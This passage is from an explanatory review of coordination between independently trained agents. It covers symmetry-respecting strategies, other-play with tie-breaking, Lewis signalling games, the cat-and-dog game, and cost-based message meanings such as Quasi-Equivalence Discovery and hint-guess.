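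"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A CLS-complete problem is as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops, so gradient methods are, in general, about the best available for teams. PPAD-complete problems are as hard as finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Computer scientists generally expect that no polynomial-time method exists for either class.

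These results concern finding any symmetry-respecting equilibrium. Finding the best common strategy is harder still, and Emmons and colleagues describe it as NP-hard. In their experiments, a single run of an optimisation method found the best known solution in as few as 24% of games, depending on the game's size, but the best of ten runs found it in at least 87%. Restarting from random points is therefore workable for small games.

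Having many symmetries can make the problem easy. In the lever game, players who respect all the symmetries choose only one number, the probability of pulling the 0.9 lever.

### How repeated play separates identical players

A strategy for a repeated game specifies what to do after each possible history, so players can follow the same strategy and still act differently once their histories differ. Suppose the taxis face the same choice every day. Both can follow the rule "toss a coin until we have gone to different places, then keep going where you went that day". They choose alike on the first day with probability ½, on the first two days with probability ¼, and so on. Over T days, the expected total is

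2T − (1 − 2⁻ᵀ)

On average, the team's total is at most one point lower than with assigned roles, however long the game lasts. Over ten days it earns about 19 points, against 20 with assigned roles and 15 if the taxis toss coins every day.

Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, studied this process where the roles are not equally attractive. In their two-player version, each player demands either the high payoff of 2 or the low payoff of 1, and both get nothing if they make the same demand. Players with the same strategy must use the same probabilities until their demands first differ. After that, the strategy can give them any pair of roles, as long as swapping their earlier demands would have swapped their roles. The paper proves that for very patient players, using a common strategy rules out essentially none of the feasible long-run payoffs.

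Some groups can coordinate without any randomness. *Gradual Guaranteed Coordination in Repeated Win-Lose Coordination Games* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2020) describes three agents who want to meet at one of two places and cannot communicate. Each agent goes to one of the places, stays if anyone else is there, and otherwise moves to the other place. The three agents start either all together or split two and one, so they are certain to meet by the second round.

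Two identical agents that miss each other cannot coordinate by following a shared rule without randomness. Each is alone, so the rule either keeps both where they are or moves both. People who meet on a pavement and repeatedly step to the same side have a similar problem. Goranko and colleagues show that players can be certain of coordinating if each is willing to wait a different number of rounds before moving, or if they have a known order of priority. Either arrangement removes the symmetry between the players in advance.

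### Using a match as a precedent

Players can also tell options apart by what has already happened in the game. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Haller and Crawford asked how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when nothing distinguishes the options at the start. They showed that players can use a precedent from earlier rounds as a focal point. In some of their examples, players use an inferior strategy early on in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

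*Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes Haller and Crawford's method. A pair of strategies is attainable if it treats alike all options that the players cannot yet distinguish, and if players in indistinguishable positions follow the same strategy. Haller and Crawford assume that the players choose an attainable pair with the highest total payoff. With two options and no common names for them, both players choose at random until they match. They can then tell the options apart and use this to stay coordinated.

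With three options, the players can do better. Both choose at random in the first round and repeat their choices if they match. If they don't match, exactly one option remains that neither has tried. Both choose it, so they are certain to match by the second round. They average ⅔ of a mismatch per game, compared with one for players who have only two options and may go on mismatching for any number of rounds.

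Precedents also eliminate the long-run loss from respecting symmetry in the colour game. Tewolde and colleagues describe a shared strategy in which each player starts by picking at random from the three colours worth 12. After a match, both repeat that colour. After a mismatch, each picks one of the two colours just played, with equal probability. The average payoff over a long game approaches 12, compared with 10 if they always choose red. They would match sooner if both chose the remaining colour of the three after a mismatch, as in the three-option game.

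*An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the difficulty of the task and the information available to players. Irrelevant information and a more complex task could interfere with this learning, and participants did not necessarily use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

### Does a match mean "repeat" or "switch"?

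Haller and Crawford mention that, with two options, players who have matched can stay coordinated either by both repeating the successful choice or by both switching options each time. Goyal and Janssen object that this leaves the original problem unsolved, since one player may repeat while the other alternates. The players then need a convention for interpreting precedents before they can use a precedent to coordinate their choices.

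They argue that no amount of successful coordination removes the difficulty, because any finite record fits many patterns that diverge later. They illustrate this with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. One player calls the two actions TOP and BOTTOM. The other calls them TOTTOM and BOP, where TOTTOM means the first player's TOP up to round t and BOTTOM afterwards. If they match for the first time in round t and both "stick to the same action", they choose differently in the next round, and each can accuse the other of having changed.

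In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability eventually learn to predict each other's play, if their initial beliefs give enough weight to what actually happens. Goyal and Janssen reply that this condition already assumes a convention, because the players would need a shared view of which patterns are worth considering. There are too many possible strategies for a player to give each one a positive probability, and a player who gives no weight to "my partner will never switch" can go on expecting a switch in the next round indefinitely.

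How players respond to a successful round depends on the game, although repeating their roles seems more natural than exchanging them. In laboratory experiments by Kuzmics and colleagues, where one role paid more than the other, people almost always ended up taking turns.

Treutlein and colleagues used the same ambiguity to show that other-play does not fully solve coordination with strangers. Their two-stage lever game has the same rules as the two-round game with ten identical levers (1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch), but only two levers.

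Neither lever stands out in the first round, so the players pull at random and earn 0 on average. If they mismatch, their positions are still symmetric, so they again earn 0 on average in the second round. If they match, which happens half the time, they can earn 1 for certain in the second round by both repeating or both switching. Either policy therefore earns an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 over the game when both players use it. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after a first-round match, and the average is −0.5.

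| | Partner repeats | Partner switches |
|---|---|---|
| Player repeats | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Player switches | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With two levers, "repeat" and "switch" both maximize the other-play objective, because after a match the players can identify the lever they both pulled and the one neither pulled. With ten levers, a player who switched would have nine to choose from, so repeating is the only optimal response to a match.

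The label-free coordination problem is to find the single learning rule that earns the most on average when every designer in the label-free coordination game uses it. A rule that sometimes returns "repeat" and sometimes "switch" satisfies the definition of other-play, because every policy it returns reaches the maximum. But it does not solve the label-free coordination problem, because a rule that always returned "repeat" would earn more.

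The experiments showed the same thing. Of 320 policies Treutlein and colleagues trained with other-play, 163 were one type and 157 the other. Agents from different runs scored an average of −0.03 when paired, close to the 0 expected from an even mix of 0.5 and −0.5.

### Breaking ties between equally good policies

No relabelling of the game turns "repeat" into "switch", so designers can tell the two policies apart without common names for the levers. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking function, which ranks the policies that reach the other-play maximum and always puts exactly one first. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free problem and that no designer can gain by abandoning it while the others keep using it.

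In practice, each designer trains several policies and records sample games for each. A program replaces every name in a record with a number showing the order in which that name first appeared. A player who pulls one lever twice produces 0, 0, and a player who changes levers produces 0, 1, whatever the levers are called. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each record into a number, and the designer keeps the policy whose records have the highest average. All the designers use the same network, so they tend to keep the same type of policy. When each designer had eight or more policies to choose from, agents from different designers earned 0.50 on average, the best possible result.

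The researchers nevertheless consider this an unsatisfactory answer to the problem of coordinating with strangers. The designers succeed because they have agreed on a network's random weights, and the problem was meant to exclude that kind of arbitrary agreement. The winning policy is arbitrary too. Only four of the 20 networks the researchers tried selected "repeat", although they find it the more reasonable policy. They accept that tie-breaking could be useful where a central authority can recommend one function to everybody, or where all designers share a natural preference, such as for simple policies.

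In some games, every policy that tie-breaking could select is unappealing. The asymmetric lever game, for example, has two players, three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if they match on the first or second lever and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they earn 1 if player 1 pulls the third lever, whatever player 2 does. The third round has no bearing on the first two, but it makes the players distinguishable.

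Under other-play, the best policies have one designated player change levers after a first-round mismatch while the other stays, which guarantees a match in the second round. The expected total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. But there is no good reason to designate one player over the other, and after a match the players can either repeat or switch, so four incompatible types of policy reach the maximum. All four appeared in training, with shares from 16% to 44%. Agents from different runs averaged a total of 0.90 when paired. Tie-breaking among 32 policies raised this to 1.97.

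Treutlein and colleagues would prefer a policy in which the players choose at random again after a mismatch. If the players also repeat their choices after a match, this policy earns 0 + ½ + 1 = 1.5, which is less than the maximum but more than other-play achieved between separate runs without tie-breaking. No solution to the label-free problem can return this policy, because the problem rewards any distinction that designers can apply consistently, even one irrelevant to the task.

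They conclude that the label-free problem is the wrong target and propose an informal replacement. In it, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning rule, but they may not share labels, random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game. Agreeing on a network's random weights would break these rules, while agreeing to "repeat what has worked" might be acceptable.

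The researchers acknowledge that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, and they do not define it formally. A preference for simplicity also requires a way to measure it, a problem Kuzmics and colleagues faced in their theory of how people share unequal roles. The most efficient way to take turns is an intricate pattern called the Thue–Morse sequence, in which the better role always goes to whoever has earned less so far. A short computer program can generate this sequence, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot. If one measures simplicity by the number of states needed, plain rotation is the better choice, and people in the laboratory chose it.

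A different definition of symmetry might remove the need for tie-breaks. Other-play has too few symmetries to rule out an arbitrary choice between "repeat" and "switch". Harsanyi and Selten's broader definition has so many that players couldn't build on a match. Treutlein and colleagues point out that it would also prevent players from learning over time what each other's messages mean, and they leave open whether an intermediate definition would avoid both problems.

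## Can interchangeable messages carry information under a symmetry constraint?

Players can sometimes tell levers apart by their rewards. A message that carries no reward or penalty is useful only if the receiver knows when the sender would have used it. When no message carries a reward or penalty or has any other direct effect on the game, players cannot use the rules to tell the messages apart.

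### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model of this kind of communication in *Convention* (1969). Chance picks one of n states. The sender sees the state and sends one of n messages. The receiver sees only the message and chooses one of n acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. If the states are equally likely, a receiver who ignores the messages is right 1/n of the time.

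In a perfect protocol, which Lewis called a signalling system, the sender uses a different message for each state and the receiver always responds with the correct act. With n states and n messages, the sender can use any of the n messages for the first state, any of the remaining n − 1 for the second, and so on, so there are n! perfect protocols. That makes two for two states, six for three, and 3,628,800 for ten. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, points out that permuting the messages of one signalling system always produces another, so a message's meaning is purely conventional.

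Now suppose the sender and the receiver come from separately trained teams, each equally likely to have learned any of the n! protocols. The sender uses its team's message for a given state, and the receiver responds correctly only if its team used the same message for that state, which has probability 1/n. Two randomly chosen protocols therefore agree on a fraction 1/n of the states on average.

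With three states, the two protocols agree on all three with probability 1/6, on exactly one with probability 1/2, and on none with probability 1/3. With ten states, a team scores 1 in self-play, but agents that did not train together average 0.1, the same as without messages.

### Why a symmetric sender conveys nothing

Renaming the messages, while leaving the states and acts alone, is a symmetry of Lewis's game. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) notes that permuting the messages in cheap talk never changes payoffs. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that permuting trained agents' messages and adapting the receiver to match leaves the team's payoff unchanged, but its members no longer understand partners who use a different permutation.

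Let σ(m | s) be the probability that the sender sends message m in state s. A sender who respects a renaming φ of the messages must satisfy

σ(φ(m) | s) = σ(m | s)

For any two messages, some renaming turns one into the other. The sender must therefore send both with the same probability in state s. That holds for every pair, so each of the n messages has probability 1/n, whatever the state. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief after message m is

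P(s | m) = P(s) σ(m | s) / Σₛ′ P(s′) σ(m | s′) = P(s) × (1/n) / (1/n) = P(s)

The receiver learns nothing about the state from the message. The argument also holds if some states are more likely than others, or if the number of messages differs from the number of states.

The receiver must also respect the renamings, so it must respond to every message in the same way. It therefore could not use the information even if the sender did break the symmetry.

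When the states are equally likely, the game has another symmetry, which renames the states together with their correct acts but does not rename the messages. A sender who respects this symmetry may send some messages more often than others, but must send each message with the same probability in every state, so the receiver's belief about the state again stays unchanged.

The proof from renaming messages applies only to a single message. With two messages in a row, a sender can pick the first at random and then either repeat it or switch to another. Renaming the messages preserves that pattern, so the convention "a repeat means state 1" respects the symmetry between messages. The convention still breaks the symmetry between equally likely states, because "a repeat means state 2" would work just as well.

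The proof also assumes that all the messages are interchangeable. If only messages within the same group are interchangeable, a symmetric sender can convey information by its choice of group, but not by its choice of message within the group. Bullard and colleagues create such distinctions by using messages that differ in cost.

### Why a Hanabi hint still has a meaning

In Hanabi, one cannot rename the colours of the hints alone. If the hint "blue" became "red" while the cards kept their colours, a player who said "red" would be pointing out blue cards, which the rules do not allow. Hints and cards have to change colour together. A player who sees the hand h and respects a renaming φ of the colours must therefore satisfy

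σ(hint φ(c) | φ(h)) = σ(hint c | h)

This condition is much weaker than the one for cheap talk, which makes all messages equally likely in a given state. The condition here relates different hints about different hands. If a player would say "blue" about a certain hand, the player must say "red" about the hand obtained by swapping the colors red and blue.

For a hint to have a symmetric meaning, "blue" must convey about blue cards exactly what "red" conveys about red cards. The five colour hints can have five different meanings, as long as one rule generates them all. For example, a team might name a colour only when the hint points out a playable card. Hu and colleagues found that their other-play agents tended to use colour hints, whatever the colour, to tell a partner to save a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would settle which card they meant.

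Suppose Hanabi players had five coloured buttons instead of colour hints, and pressing a button only lit a lamp of that colour. Because no rule connects the lamps to the cards, one could rename the buttons separately from the cards, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 renamings instead of 120. A symmetric player who presses a button for the first time must choose among the five with equal probability, whatever cards the partner holds. People would probably press the blue button for blue cards, but they would be relying on a shared label. A team trained together could learn to use the buttons without relying on the names.

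Bayes' rule separates the two ways in which a hint can be informative. Suppose a player receives hint m and observes o, the set of cards it points out. Leaving aside earlier play, the player's belief about the hidden hand is

P(h | m, o) ∝ P(h) × P(o | h, m) × σ(m | h)

The rules determine the middle factor, and the partner's strategy determines the last. With cheap talk, the receiver observes only the message, so the middle factor is the same for every state. Only the last factor could then carry information, but symmetry makes it the same for every state too.

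In Hanabi, the middle factor is zero for every hand that doesn't fit the hint. This is the hint's grounded information. It doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so restricting that strategy cannot remove it. The last factor can also vary under symmetry, which is how a colour hint can convey that a card is playable.

### The cat-and-dog game

Respecting symmetry gains nothing in Lewis's game. Symmetric players score 1/n with any partner. Players with a perfect protocol score 1 with a training partner but average 1/n with a stranger. Other-play gives both kinds of policy the same value, because a misunderstood message is no worse than an uninformative one. Avoiding arbitrary signals helps only if misunderstandings are penalized or the players have a better option than signaling.

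The cat-and-dog game, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*, has both features. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot see it. Alice has four options:

- Signal "on" with a light, which is free.
- Signal "off", which is also free.
- Reveal the pet to Bob, which costs the team 3.
- Bail out, which ends the game with a payoff of 1.

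If Alice doesn't bail, Bob then guesses "cat" or "dog". The team earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Bob can also bail, for a payoff of 1.

Two signalling codes work perfectly. In one, "on" means cat and "off" means dog, and the other reverses these meanings. If Alice and Bob use the same code, they earn 10. If they use opposite codes, Bob is always wrong and they lose 10. Strangers who are equally likely to have learned either code therefore average ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If Alice reveals the pet, Bob guesses correctly without any code, and the team earns −3 + 10 = 7.

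| Policy | With a training partner | With strangers, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with a code | 10 | 0 |
| Reveal the pet | 7 | 7 |
| Alice bails out | 1 | 1 |

Forkel and colleagues write out the symmetry that makes the two codes equivalent. It swaps "cat" and "dog" in what Alice sees, in what Bob sees after a reveal, and in Bob's guesses, but leaves the light signals unchanged. If Alice respects this symmetry, she must signal "on" equally often for cats and for dogs. When Bob sees the light on, each pet is still equally likely. A guess would earn 0 on average, so he does better by bailing out for 1.

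A symmetric team can therefore get at most 1 by signalling, and its best policy is to reveal the pet. Revealing respects the symmetry because Bob's guess changes along with the pet. As with a colour hint in Hanabi, the rules ensure that Bob receives the information, so he does not have to interpret Alice's choice.

Alice and Bob could also use a mixed code, in which Alice reveals cats and uses the light only for dogs, so that either signal means dog. They would earn 7 for cats and 10 for dogs, an average of 8.5. Alice can toss a coin between "on" and "off", so the code requires no arbitrary choice between them, but it does require one between cats and dogs. If she meets a Bob whose team revealed dogs instead, he guesses "cat" whenever he sees a signal. They then earn 7 for cats and lose 10 for dogs, an average of −1.5. Over both kinds of partner, the mixed code averages 3.5, half of what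 always revealing earns.

### When revealing is expensive

If revealing reduces the payoff by 8 instead of 3, the best symmetric policy earns only 10 − 8 = 2, while a matched code still earns 10. For any reduction c below 9, a symmetric team does best to reveal and earns 10 − c, which is c less than a team with a code earns. If c is above 9, the symmetric team does better to bail out. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the players meet partners who know their code.

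A high cost also makes revealing depend more on a reliable partner. Suppose Bob sees the pet and guesses, but names it correctly only with probability q. Revealing at a cost of 8 earns

−8 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 18

This is more than the 1 that Alice gets for bailing out only if q is above 0.95. If the cost is 3, q only has to be above 0.7.

Forkel and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents with a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. A large enough bonus stops the agents from settling on an arbitrary code. When the penalty for revealing the pet was 3, a large bonus led the agents to reveal it and guess correctly. When the penalty was 8, the method never found the best symmetric policy. The agents broke the symmetry with a small bonus, and with a large one Bob was too unreliable for Alice to risk revealing the pet, so she bailed out.

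In Hu and colleagues' original version, revealing the pet reduces the reward by 5, and Bob earns 0.5 if he bails out. They trained ten self-play teams and paired every Alice with every Bob. About half the pairs earned 10 and the rest lost 10. Agents trained by a form of level-k reasoning also failed. At the first level, Alice bailed out because she had learned the best reply to a partner who acts at random, and such a partner would not make use of a revealed pet. At higher levels, the agents went straight to arbitrary codes that clashed with those of other runs. Hayler and colleagues found that language models often choose an arbitrary signal in this game too.

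### Can a population settle the meanings first?

Human languages are full of arbitrary signals that strangers understand, so one might expect artificial agents to develop a shared language too. Lewis explained signalling conventions as rational choices by people with common knowledge, which *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes as facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection and, in some cases, simple forms of learning.

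Skyrms's basic model is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. A simplified case with two equally likely states shows how these dynamics break a symmetry. Suppose there is a population of senders and a population of receivers, and each member uses one of the two perfect codes, A or B. A share ½ + ε of the senders and ½ + δ of the receivers use A, where ε and δ are small.

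A sender who uses A meets a receiver with the same code with probability ½ + δ, and so earns ½ + δ on average. A sender who uses B earns ½ − δ. The share of senders with code A then changes at a rate equal to the product of the two codes' shares and the difference in their payoffs, which is about ¼ × 2δ. The same reasoning applies to receivers:

dε/dt ≈ δ/2 and dδ/dt ≈ ε/2

If both populations lean slightly towards A, each makes A work better for the other, and the lead grows until everyone uses A. A slight lean towards B likewise ends with everyone using B. An exactly even split would persist, but almost any disturbance starts the process. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) summarises Skyrms's view that meaning emerges when the symmetry breaks and a population converges on one of several signalling systems. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*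 (2025) derives conditions under which a population with no systematic link between signals and meanings becomes unstable, so chance fluctuations can start communication.

Skyrms reports that the replicator dynamics leads to a perfect code from almost any starting point in the full game with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. It can fail to do so in larger or less balanced games. If one state is much more likely than the other, receivers may settle on the act for that state and ignore the messages. With three equally likely states, a population can get stuck using one message for two of them, so the receiver is right only two times in three.

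Even when a perfect code emerges, it helps only those who share the population's history. Whether a population ends up with A or B depends on which gets an accidental early lead, so two populations that develop separately will have different codes about half the time. A sender from one and a receiver from the other then either understand each other perfectly or are always wrong. On average they do no better than if they ignored the messages. A self-play training run is much like one of these populations, with the random seed determining which code gets the early lead. Skyrms's model therefore helps explain how independently trained agents develop incompatible codes.

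Two agents from the same population could communicate, but they would rely on a convention settled before they met, which zero-shot coordination excludes. A receiver also cannot learn the sender's code during a single game. In the signalling games that *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes, the receiver learns what messages mean from rewards over many rounds.

Strangers who play several rounds together can build a code by treating an earlier round as a precedent, as Crawford and Haller proposed. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice could signal at random in the first round while Bob guesses at random, which earns them 0 on average. Bob can then tell from the payoff which pet it was. If both keep that signal for that pet and use the other signal for the other pet, they earn 10 in every later round.

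Building a code earns 10(T − 1) on average over T rounds, compared with 7T for always revealing if each reveal subtracts 3 from the reward. The code therefore earns more from four rounds on (30 against 28 at T = 4). If each reveal subtracts 8, the code earns more from two rounds on. Both players must still interpret the precedent in the same way, since Alice could just as consistently swap the signals after every round. In a single round the players have no precedent, and revealing earns more with either deduction.

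## What gives a message the same meaning to independently trained agents?

Independently trained agents cannot interpret each other's messages when sending them carries no penalty and all topics are equally common, because renaming the messages or the topics would not change the game. To arrive at the same meanings, the agents need shared knowledge that links particular messages to particular topics. Researchers have tried using the penalty for sending a message, the features it shares with its topic, its visual resemblance to the topic, and the direction of a partner's attention.

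### Cheap messages for common topics

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which of two events has happened. One happens 70% of the time and the other 30%. The sender has two signals, which use 1 and 2 units of energy. If the 1-unit signal stands for the more common event, the sender uses 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 units on average. With the opposite code, the average is 1.7. Both codes are unambiguous, but an independently trained agent that knows the signals' energy use and the events' frequencies can work out which code uses less energy on average.

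The same holds for any number of topics and messages. Suppose topic i is more common than topic j, with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, but its message costs more, cᵢ against cⱼ. Exchanging the two messages saves

(pᵢ − pⱼ)(cᵢ − cⱼ)

on average. The cheapest clear code therefore gives the cheapest message to the most common topic, the next cheapest to the next most common, and so on.

The saving is zero if either bracket is zero. If all messages cost the same, the players can still rename the messages, and if all topics are equally common, they can still rename the topics. When all the costs differ and all the frequencies differ, neither renaming is possible. Cost and frequency together remove the symmetry, so the players need no further rule to choose between equally good codes.

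Bullard and colleagues based their 2021 paper on this idea. They assume that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second topic is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With five topics, the frequencies are about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%. The incentive to order topics correctly is much weaker for rare ones. If two messages differ in cost by one unit, assigning them the wrong way round adds 0.22 units to the average cost for the two most common topics but only 0.02 for the two rarest. Strangers who estimated the frequencies separately could easily rank the last two differently.

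### How Quasi-Equivalence Discovery works

In practice, some messages will have the same cost. Bullard and colleagues describe a robot that signals by moving to a square on a grid, while a camera records where it stops. The cost is the number of steps, and several squares are equally far away. Teams trained by self-play will give these squares arbitrary meanings.

Other-play prevents this if the designer can list the interchangeable messages in advance. Bullard and colleagues propose an algorithm, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, that finds them by comparing trained teams. Training is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy, so the differences between teams indicate which messages are interchangeable. The algorithm only has to find the symmetries of the game that lead to good policies that don't work together.

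It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a list of relabellings that contains only the one that changes nothing.
2. Train several teams with other-play, using the relabellings on the list. In the first round, this is ordinary self-play. Keep only the teams with the best scores.
3. Pair agents from different teams. If they do about as well as with their training partners, stop.
4. Otherwise, compare the teams two at a time and search for a relabelling that turns one team's policy into the other's.
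5. Add every relabelling that gives a close enough match to the list, and return to step 2.

In step 4, the algorithm adjusts the relabelling φ to minimise

L(φ) = E_τ D_KL( πᵢ(a | τ) ‖ πⱼ(φ(a) | φ(τ)) )

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the policies of the two teams, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. For example, if one team uses message 3 for a topic and another uses message 4, and they otherwise agree, swapping the labels 3 and 4 in one team's policy makes the two policies match exactly.

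The method depends on good policies in step 2, and Bullard and colleagues warn that poor ones can lead the algorithm to wrong equivalences. Suppose one team uses a high-cost message for a common topic. Comparing it with an efficient team could produce a relabelling that swaps high-cost and low-cost messages. Other-play would then treat those messages as equivalent, and the agents could no longer use the difference in cost.

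### Five topics and seventeen messages

The main experiment had five topics with Zipf frequencies and 17 possible messages. One message had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with the same cost within each group. An easier version had ten messages, each with a different cost. The score is the probability that the receiver assigns to the correct topic, averaged over ten pairs of agents. A receiver that ignores the messages and always names the most common topic scores 0.44.

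| Training method | Ten costs: training partner | Ten costs: strangers | Five costs: training partner | Five costs: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play with known symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When each message had a different cost, independently trained agents understood each other if the researchers discarded the weaker self-play runs. Only one code was best, so the remaining runs had all found it.

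With five cost levels, even the best self-play runs were incompatible with each other. The lowest-cost clear code uses the lowest-cost message for the most common topic and the four messages at the next cost level for the other topics. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign those four messages. Two independently trained agents with such codes always agree on the most common topic and agree on each of the others a quarter of the time, so they should score about 0.44 + 0.56/4 = 0.58, close to the measured 0.57.

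The example also shows why the algorithm needs several rounds. Once a team learns that the four messages in the second group are interchangeable, it can use that group for only one topic. The lowest-cost option for the remaining three topics is then the third group, where the teams again make arbitrary choices. Further comparisons can reveal those equivalences too, until each topic has its own cost level.

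An independently trained agent can understand the resulting code, but the code uses more energy, which the scores in the table don't include. If the five levels use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of energy, the self-play code averages about 1.6 units per message and the symmetry-respecting code about 2.2.

Bullard and colleagues then removed the differences in cost, the differences in frequency, or both. The scores are for strangers trained with Quasi-Equivalence Discovery.

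| | Equally common topics | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Messages with different costs | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Without either difference, the messages carry no usable information, as the symmetry argument predicts. The score of 0.27 is below the 0.44 that a receiver would get by always naming the most common topic, because the training rewarded receivers for accurate probabilities. A receiver that assigns each topic a probability equal to its true frequency gives the correct topic about 0.28 on average.

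This is an early result from a very small problem. The agents sent a single message about one of five topics, and their neural networks had no hidden layers. The independently trained agents also learned from the same costs and frequencies. The experiment shows that cost and frequency can determine what a message means, but it doesn't show that agents would find the right code in a more realistic task.

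### Robot arms and larger games

A study with simulated robot arms suggests that finding such a code is much harder when the messages are movements. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) gave each sender a four-jointed arm and trained it to signal topics whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, while using little energy. The receivers almost perfectly understood the senders they had trained with, but not those from other teams.

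The researchers therefore trained a separate observer on some of the senders and tested it on others. This is easier than a first meeting without preparation, because the observer has already seen how other senders signal. The observer saw the whole movement in one condition and only a number for the energy used in another.

| Number of topics | Always naming the most common topic | Observer sees the movement | Observer sees only the energy |
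|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The observer did much better when it saw only the energy figure than when it saw the whole movement. A movement has many features that vary arbitrarily between senders, and the observer did not learn to ignore them and focus on energy. Even with the energy figure, its score fell as the number of topics grew. During training on five topics, the most common topic almost always had the lowest-energy movement, but the energy ranking of the rarer topics kept changing, as one would expect when their order makes little difference to the energy used.

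Agents may also fail to develop efficient codes if the task gives them no reason to. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that early simulations did not reproduce the tendency of human languages to use short words for common things. Researchers reproduced it by building in a bias towards efficiency. Independently trained agents can rely on such a bias only if their designers all chose to add it. Bullard and colleagues consider energy a better basis for coordination because the environment penalizes every agent for using it.

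*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of learning equivalences from trained policies to larger games. Each designer trains a set of self-play teams, searches for relabellings that keep those teams' scores high, and uses them in other-play. The relabellings do not have to preserve the rules of the game. In a small example, two players can match on an action that is rewarded immediately or on one that is rewarded a step later. Swapping the actions changes the course of the game but not the total reward, so the method treats them as equivalent.

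In Hanabi, agents trained this way averaged 21.64 points with strangers, compared with 8.61 for other-play with the 120 colour permutations. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, the average score with strangers rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score with training partners fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores therefore shrank mostly because agents played worse with their training partners. These experiments show that designers can learn useful equivalences in larger games, but they do not test whether cost and frequency can fix the meanings of messages there.

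### Features that messages and topics have in common

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game called hint-guess with the example of a customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper and might point to a red hat to ask for strawberries. In the game, two players each have five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players see both hands. One of the guesser's cards is the target, and only the hinter knows which. The hinter shows one card from their own hand, and the guesser chooses a card. Both receive a reward of 1 if the chosen card has the same number and letter as the target. The researchers shuffled the cards so that players could not use their positions as a code.

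People tend to hint with a card that resembles the target. They can also reason about hints the other player did not give. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the target were 1B, the hinter would have shown 1B, so a hint of 3C should mean 2A, even though 3C and 2A share neither a number nor a letter.

Ma and colleagues compared several kinds of neural network. A standard network receives a description of the cards and returns a value for each action, but receives no description of the actions. Another network receives the number and letter of a possible action and those of the cards. It uses attention, a mechanism that compares its inputs with one another, so it can easily represent how similar two cards are. A player who chooses at random scores 0.28.

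| Agents | With a training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, self-play | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Standard network, other-play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Attention with action features, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Attention, runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Attention, runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The attention network narrowed the agents' codes to two. In some runs, agents learned to match similar cards, while in others they learned to match cards with as little in common as possible. Agents understood strangers who used the same code and almost never understood those who used the opposite one. Off-belief learning, which prevents agents from relying on conventions, did no better than chance.

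Other-play helped little, even when agents played with their training partners. Ma and colleagues relabelled the numbers and letters in both hands together, so agents could have used a code that matched similar cards and still respected the symmetries. The low score therefore suggests that the standard network had trouble learning such a code.

The rules of hint-guess are symmetric even though the cards share features. The reward depends on whether the guess matches the target, and no rule compares the hinter's cards with the guesser's. One could rename the numbers and letters in the hinter's hand alone without changing the game, unlike the colours in Hanabi's hints. A hint of 2B for a target of 2B therefore relies on a shared label. Both players must recognise that the cards have the same features and expect similarity to favour a match.

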